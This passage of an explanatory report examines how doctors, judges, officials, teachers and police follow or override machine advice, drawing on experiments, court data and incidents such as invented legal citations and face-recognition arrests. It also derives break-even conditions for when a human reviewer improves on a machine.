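Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first without help and then with an AI's advice. This let them count how often wrong advice overturned a right judgment. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, the expert moved across that line to agree with it. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led the expert to abandon a right answer in the other 38.

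The 7% figure comes from those 38 judgments, and earlier medical studies that counted errors the same way found rates between 6% and 11%. The figure looks low next to the mammography results partly because it is a share of all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, where this kind of error could not occur. If, for example, the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong in 150 of the judgments, experts switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 25% of those.

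The count could also be too high. An expert who said 27% the first time might have said 23% weeks later even without advice. If the AI's estimate was also below 25%, the change would be counted as a right answer abandoned because of the AI. A group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Rosbach and colleagues studied errors from a working AI model, whereas Dratsch and Qazi used invented ones. The image-recognition model, trained on one collection of breast cancer images, was highly accurate on about half the study images and made substantial errors on the rest. It still improved the experts' estimates on average, reducing their mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with the AI, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than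 the reverse. A hospital that tracked only the average error would therefore miss some of the mistakes that matter most for treatment.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all these studies, the doctors had to spot a wrong answer without learning what happened to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting a bad system when they can see the outcomes. Physicians recruited online each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

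In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The best way to help the patients was to treat all but a few, who would be left untreated to learn whether the drug worked. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

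A rough calculation suggests why the physicians did not learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong. At those treatment rates, a typical physician would see about 19 of 27 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 12 of 17 in the other, or about 70% in each. But about 19 of all 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered and only 14 of the others, because more of the others had gone untreated. A physician who remembered the recoveries without comparing rates would have concluded that the labels were right. Following the labels had produced the evidence that seemed to confirm them, and about five fewer patients recovered as a result.

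In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless because 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. The labels probably explain the 20-point gap in ratings, but they don't necessarily explain why the physicians thought the drug worked at all, since people often overrate a treatment when most patients would have recovered without it.

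Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels or got them from a human. The participants had described themselves as doctors, and they knew nothing about each patient except the label. Vinas and colleagues did not tell them how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and suggest that they probably assumed it was validated. This was initially reasonable, since medical training encourages doctors to follow tested protocols. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug, although attitudes did matter among the online workers who checked emissions figures. Hospitals should not rely on doctors to discover from their own patients that a system is wrong. Someone has to compare outcomes across the groups, including among patients the doctors treated against the system's advice.

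### What the results mean at a 5% error rate

The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set, 47% of Chen's cases and half of the cases in Qazi's treatment group. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. Researchers have a good reason to use such high rates, because at 5% a radiologist who read 40 images would see only two errors, too few to measure their effect. But the high rates make the drop in a study's average score a poor guide to the drop in a clinic. The drop on each case with wrong advice can be a better guide, if used with caution.

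Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of cases, or 50 in every 1,000. The table multiplies the loss per wrong output by 50.

| Study | Loss per case with wrong advice | Compared with | Extra errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 60 points | right suggestions on other images | 30 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 37 points | right suggestions on other images | 18 |
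| Qazi and colleagues, leading diagnosis | about 37 points | sound advice | 18 |
| Yan Chen's team, cancers the AI missed | 32 points | the same readers alone | 16 per 1,000 cancers |

Only Chen's figure compares doctors using the AI with the same doctors working alone, the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to buy a system. If each wrong output lowers performance by 32 points and 5% of outputs are wrong, the average loss is 1.6 points, which a gain of 1.7 points on the other 95% of cases would offset. At the 47% error rate in Chen's experiment, the AI would have to add 28 points on the remaining cases to offset the loss. An experiment could therefore show AI badly harming doctors' performance even if the same doctors, with the same habits, would benefit from it at work. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found more cancers.

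This calculation assumes that doctors would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, but they may well catch fewer as they become complacent. At the detection rates in Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists would leave about 40 of the 50 errors uncorrected and very experienced ones about 27. If both groups stopped checking altogether, all 50 would go uncorrected. Complacency could therefore do more damage among very experienced radiologists, adding about 23 uncorrected errors compared with about 10 among inexperienced ones.

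Real errors also don't fall evenly across patients. A system that is wrong 5% of the time overall might be wrong 30% of the time for people with both a blood clot and a fever, and the error rates used in experiments would be realistic for those patients. Errors may also cluster in hard cases that a doctor would have got wrong alone. The system then adds less harm, but the doctor is also less likely to catch its mistakes. Average error rates also don't show how severe the errors are.

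There is less evidence from real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, because the comparison did not separate right assessments from wrong ones.

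*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Patients received unnecessary drugs in about 10% of the cases. The clinicians caught the other three quarters of the errors, a much higher share than the radiologists caught, perhaps because a clinician can check the tracing itself.

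These figures suggest that doctors correct between a fifth and three-quarters of wrong outputs. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, about 12 to 40 errors per 1,000 cases would go uncorrected. A hospital that hasn't measured its own correction rate should expect it to be near the low end of this range if its reviewers are inexperienced or if checking an output takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

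## How courts, welfare offices, police and armed forces use machine advice

Outside medicine, the evidence on over-reliance is mixed. Judges, like doctors, get advice in the form of predictions about individual people, but in the best trial of such advice, judges' decisions went against it in about a quarter of cases. Some officials reject sound advice, others catch faulty scores, and lawyers have filed briefs citing court decisions that do not exist. Experiments and court data can show how often people follow advice, while incident reports show only that people have followed it in particular cases.

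### A bail score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the scores and the recommendation to the judicial officer and the lawyers in only half of the hearings, chosen at random.

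Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA recommendation made the same decision in 75.5% of cases, while judges who did not see it agreed with it in 69.9%, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, says that judges with the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate for judges without it.

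The advice affected which people were given cash bail more than how many were. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges required it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they did not. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they required cash bail in 11% of cases if they saw it and 15% if they did not. Overall, about 25% of people were given cash bail whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the judge had the score, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the trial's final report. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less.

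It is hard to tell whether these decisions were better, because nobody learns how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment still allows a comparison. If 2,000 arrested people are randomly divided into two equal groups, about the same unknown number in each would miss court if released without cash bail. Suppose judges release 700 people in each group this way, and 100 miss court in the first group but only 80 in the second. The second group's judges made fewer wrong releases. They also released 620 people who came to court, compared with 600, so they demanded cash from about 20 fewer people who would have come without it.

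Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in new crimes (28% of people with the PSA and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but some hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women whatever their risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

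The judges did not necessarily misuse good advice. Griffin and colleagues think the PSA probably sorted people poorly, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If both explanations are right, even a judge who used the score perfectly could not have improved the results much.

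Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that if the judges had followed every PSA recommendation, they would have demanded cash bail unnecessarily more often than they did. The same was true of recommendations from Llama 3, an openly available language model given the same facts about each person. When the concern is missed court dates, the judges' decisions were clearly better than the PSA's recommendations if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing somebody who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data do not settle which is better.

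### Most judges who override do worse than the algorithm

In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, by contrast, most judges would have made better bail decisions if they had overridden an algorithm's recommendations less often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers decisions made there between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

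A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which is not a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. If more of the people she chose missed court or were arrested again, her overrides had released riskier defendants in place of safer ones. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers relied on cases being assigned almost at random to about 60 judges, some of whom released many more people than others.

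On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random.

The two groups of judges were alike in age, politics and years on the bench, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In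 a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The law there tells bail judges to consider only missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who pursues some other aim may be acting on principle, but she is still doing worse at the job the law gives her. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked at violent crime alone or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

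These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the score, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. In Dane County, the score-based recommendations were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%, so much of the score's disadvantage came from being harsher. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness by fixing the release rate. The city's algorithm also predicted misconduct well, nearly as well as more sophisticated methods, whereas Dane County's scores did not predict it well.

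Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores. They cite work by Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, where a risk score's influence on sentencing fell over time, whereas complacency would have increased it. The frequent overrides are weaker evidence against over-reliance, because a judge can reject a lot of advice and still accept the part that is wrong. According to the city's figures, false overrides are a problem there, as most judges changed good recommendations into bad decisions more often than they corrected bad ones.

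The form of the advice may matter as well. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change how much blame judges risk, which could influence them even when they don't believe the advice. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it, but a judge who went against one has to answer for the decision alone.

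### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, a pattern that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. They tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert.

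In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias in the sense of special deference to machines. The second, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again there was no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and from a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the affair, so they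 may never have shown the bias.

The Virginia sentencing data show a pattern similar to that in the second experiment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, they tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants and more lenient ones to defendants who were married or employed. Facts about the cases that the data did not include could explain some of this. But it shows how a score that ignores race can still contribute to unequal results if judges apply its lenient recommendations more readily to some people than to others.

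People also follow advice selectively for reasons other than prejudice. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explanations did not change how much they trusted the recommendations. Following advice in this way protects against errors that strike an officer as odd, but not against errors the officer would have made too. When officer and system agree, a supervisor may mistake this for two independent opinions, although the officer never had a reason to look further.

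### Hotline workers who resisted faulty scores

The clearest case of officials catching machine errors in practice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Besides the caller's account, they can look up hundreds of items of administrative data about the family, far too many to review for each call. The county therefore introduced a tool that condenses the data into one risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

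After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault made it miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to compare decisions on correct and incorrect scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that the tool changed workers' decisions overall, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

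*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, attributes this to the workers' access to the correct information in the county's data systems. The workers also had evidence from the call itself, which did not pass through the tool.

The study is limited because the fault did not occur at random, so the wrong scores may have come up in cases where the call alone made the right decision fairly clear. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but that does not mean they reliably caught them. Still, these were experienced staff making real decisions, and they did not know that researchers would later study how they handled the errors.

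### Teachers who thought an AI had done the marking

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the belief alone that a machine produced an answer makes experts less willing to correct it. In their preregistered experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and gave it a mark of their own. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Either four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, or only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half read that an AI had.

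A teacher who left the suggested mark unchanged would end up three points from the fair mark. When a colleague suggested a harsh mark, teachers ended up 1.4 points away on average. When the same mark came from an AI, they ended up 0.3 points further away after statistical adjustment, an increase of 22%. When the suggested mark was lenient, they ended up about 1.9 points away if it came from a colleague and 1.8 if it came from an AI, which is not a significant difference.

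So the label mattered only for harsh marks, and even there less than the mark itself. Teachers in every group adjusted the marks much too little, although the list showed the fair mark. That looks more like anchoring than trust in machines. Lenient marks produced larger errors overall than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them, perhaps because teachers are reluctant to lower a student from 5 to 2.

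Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they saw it as competent and responsible. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the researchers asked about competence only after teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

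Each teacher marked one invented exercise, was not accountable to a student, and was rewarded with a €0.50 donation to charity. Marking is also harder outside the experiment, because teachers have no list of correct answers. They might rely on the AI more in real marking, or they might read more carefully because the mark counts.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have accepted false AI output that they could have caught with a few minutes' checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Checking the cases required a source independent of the chatbot, such as a legal database.

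Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions that deal with material hallucinated by AI. It held more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. Many involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to look up a case, but many others involve lawyers, who could lose their licences.

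Judges have let invented cases through too. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case, which the husband's lawyer had drafted and the trial judge had signed, because it relied on decisions that appeared not to exist. The same year, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings. They later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, so the two withdrawn rulings were failures of procedure and are little evidence of whether that review would have found the errors.

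This contrasts oddly with the bail studies, in which judges often went against a score. One likely reason is that a bail judge has her own view of the defendant and regards the decision as hers. A busy judge reading a draft normally trusts its writer on supporting details such as citations, and an invented case doesn't look wrong until somebody searches for it.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

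Police departments that use face recognition usually tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find other evidence before an arrest. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 US departments had arrested people after a match, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight people.

The first publicly known case shows how a check can be carried out and still add almost nothing. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to an old driving-licence photo of Williams. Detectives then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had seen only the video the image came from, not the theft itself.

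Even a real eyewitness would have been less useful than the detectives may have thought. The software searches a very large collection of photos for the face most like the one in the image. If it finds the wrong person, that person will probably look a lot like the thief, so a witness asked to pick out the thief is likely to make the same mistake. Phone records, or a question about where Williams had been that day, would have tested the match with evidence that didn't depend on his face.

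### Reported target checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published allegations that the Israeli army rushed the approval of targets in its war in Gaza. Their report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. According to the report, the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

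The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that such tools only assist analysts, who must independently check whether each target meets the conditions set by international law and the military's own directives.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the published accounts, because the officers were anonymous and few, and the military has not released records of how long its analysts took or how many proposed targets they rejected. If the officer's description is accurate, spending more than 20 seconds on the same check would not have solved the problem, because confirming that a target is male would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake but could not reveal that a man had no connection with an armed group.

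In an experiment published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how hard the task was, how confident people felt and how well tested the adviser was said to be.

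If the same is true of soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system could make them rely on it more than no introduction would. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign participants their level of AI knowledge, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways.

### Why incidents give no rate

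We can't tell from these incidents how often reviewers miss errors. The detection rate is the number of errors that reviewers correct divided by the number the machine makes, and a list of incidents contains neither figure. If 500 filings with citations invented by chatbots had reached a court, Charlotin's database would look the same whether lawyers had caught 99% of 50,000 such drafts or half of 1,000.

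The count also misses some of the errors that got through, because it includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about. Errors in court filings are unusually likely to be found, since the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the citations. A family that a welfare office wrongly turns down may never learn that a score played a part. A wrongly arrested man may accept a plea bargain, and his case will then look like a success for the software. Courts could therefore have the most known incidents and still be better at catching errors than institutions that have reported none.

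Growth in the number of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may be using AI, or judges may have started checking citations. The total could rise even if newer models invent fewer citations per filing.

Incidents can show where a check broke down, which experiments often cannot. An experiment on bail scores, for example, would not have revealed that a court might publish a draft before anyone had reviewed it. Incidents also show that having a professional licence and a public reputation is not always enough to make someone do a five-minute search. To learn how often this happens, a court would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including filings nobody had complained about, and find out which filings a lawyer had drafted with AI.

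## Deciding whether a person should have the final say

Organisations should first ask whether giving a person the final say over a machine's output improves the decisions. A reviewer who catches many errors can still do more harm than good by changing correct answers. Organisations often assume that a person should approve the output, and only ask how to help that person check it.

### Three benchmarks and a break-even point

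An organisation needs to know how often the person is right alone, how often the machine is right alone, and how often the two are right together on the same kind of case. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than either the person or the machine alone. A hospital deciding whether its doctors should be able to overrule a system needs to know how well the system does alone as well as how much it helps them. The students in Skitka's flight experiment, for example, did better with an automated aid than without it, but hardly better than the aid alone.

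For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to scan a patient for a blood clot, the comparison with the machine comes down to the three rates e, d and f. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and she changed it:

joint accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ed

The machine alone is right in a share 1 − e of cases. Subtracting this from the joint accuracy leaves ed − (1 − e)f, so the reviewer improves on the machine only if

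ed > (1 − e)f

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects a machine error, and the right side is the share in which she changes a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and she corrects half of those, a gain of 25 cases. She loses that gain if she also changes 25 of the 950 right answers, a false override rate of only 2.6%. The table shows the highest false override rate at which a reviewer does not lower overall accuracy.

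| Machine error rate (e) | If she corrects 25% of errors | If she corrects 50% | If she corrects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 20% |

Giving a reviewer the final say improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. Somebody who overrides at random will fail this test with any machine that is right more than half the time. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help, because it is likely to make them override more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. If there are more than two possible answers, an override should count as right only when it replaces a wrong answer with the correct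 one, since swapping one wrong diagnosis for another gains nothing.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose missing a clot is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. If the machine's answer is "no clot", correcting one error does as much good as wrongly overturning ten right answers does harm, so the condition becomes 10ed > (1 − e)f. With e at 5% and d at 50%, the reviewer can order unnecessary scans for up to about 26% of the patients the machine rightly cleared before her review does more harm than good. If the machine's answer is "clot", the weights are reversed, and at the same rates she can wrongly cancel no more than about 0.26% of the scans that were needed. The hospital might therefore let any doctor add a scan but require a second opinion before anyone cancels one. It has to measure the three rates separately for each answer, since they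 will probably differ.

### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger for decisions (−0.27). Tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

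It mattered a great deal who was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
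| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Compared with the AI alone, involving people raised the number of correct decisions by 17 per hundred in the bird task and lowered it by four per hundred in the review task. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference must lie in what people could contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so poor judgment about when to trust themselves led to wrong decisions.

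The average of −0.23 does not predict the result at any particular hospital, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were students or online workers. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human–AI pair, because the researchers chose the better of the two single performers after seeing the scores, and that performer may have been lucky. People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same set of papers and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat better results, though the paper describes the difference as tentative.

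The same pattern appears in studies of newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and combine experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The agents could have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two reviews, one done by hand and one automated, reached the same conclusion from largely separate evidence.

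In the newer review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so dividing the work may not explain the result. The 2024 review found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, so it provided little evidence on whether doing so helps.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

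A large experiment with radiologists shows that pairing competent people with a good AI can fail to improve accuracy. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw each X-ray either by itself or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

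The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates about 18% of the way toward the AI's. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made the radiologists less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, improved the radiologists' estimates by about 4%.

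Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, and they treated it as independent of their own evidence even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on the X-ray puts the probability at 50%. The AI also gives 50%, because of the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she will reason that it raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, multiply her own odds by nine, and end up at 90%. Even if she gives it only a quarter of the weight that separate evidence would deserve, she will end up at about 63%, which is still too high.

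In the researchers' model, a radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough, so that error alone would not have made the radiologists worse. But she can adjust in the wrong direction if she double-counts evidence she shares with the AI, which is why the AI did harm when it was uncertain.

This does not necessarily contradict the mammography experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions. Those radiologists saw a single suggested category, whereas the radiologists here saw probabilities. People can also give a machine too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. In both experiments, the organisation could not count on the radiologist to combine the machine's output well with their own judgement.

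The researchers then used the AI's estimate to work out who should decide each case. They counted $10 for a radiologist's time and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. For airspace opacity, a kind of cloudiness in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

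This result depends on how radiologists currently use the AI. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would be for them to use it in many more cases. The calculation also treats one condition at a time, while a radiologist checks an X-ray for all of them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for generative AI. Unlike a second opinion on the same image, a reasoning system that points to a nurse's note the doctor has missed gives her new evidence.

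### Reviewing everything, routing cases or pooling judgments

Having a person review every output is the simplest arrangement, but it spreads her attention evenly over cases where the machine is strong and cases where it is weak. Routing sends her only the cases where the machine has low confidence. Suppose a machine has high confidence in 800 of 1,000 cases and gets eight of them wrong, and has low confidence in the other 200 and gets 42 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 3% of the right answers. If she reviews everything, she corrects 25 errors and introduces about 29, so the results are worse than the machine's alone. If she reviews only the 200 low-confidence cases, she corrects 21 errors and introduces about five, a net gain of 16 correct answers in a fifth of the time.

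The drawback is that nobody looks at the eight errors the machine made with high confidence. A system that overlooks the swollen calf may still give pneumonia a very high confidence score, so a hospital has to test whether high-confidence outputs are more often right, and should also send a random sample of them to a doctor. Pranav Rajpurkar, who is one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles between radiologists and AI in the July 2025 editorial that RSNA (2025) publicised. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

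A less drastic kind of routing has worked well in real care. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either double reading or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

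| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate in the last row was the trial's main measure, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the radiologists missed. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if it raised this rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The arrangement therefore met the standard, although the reduction could be due to chance. The AI arrangement also saved radiologists' time.

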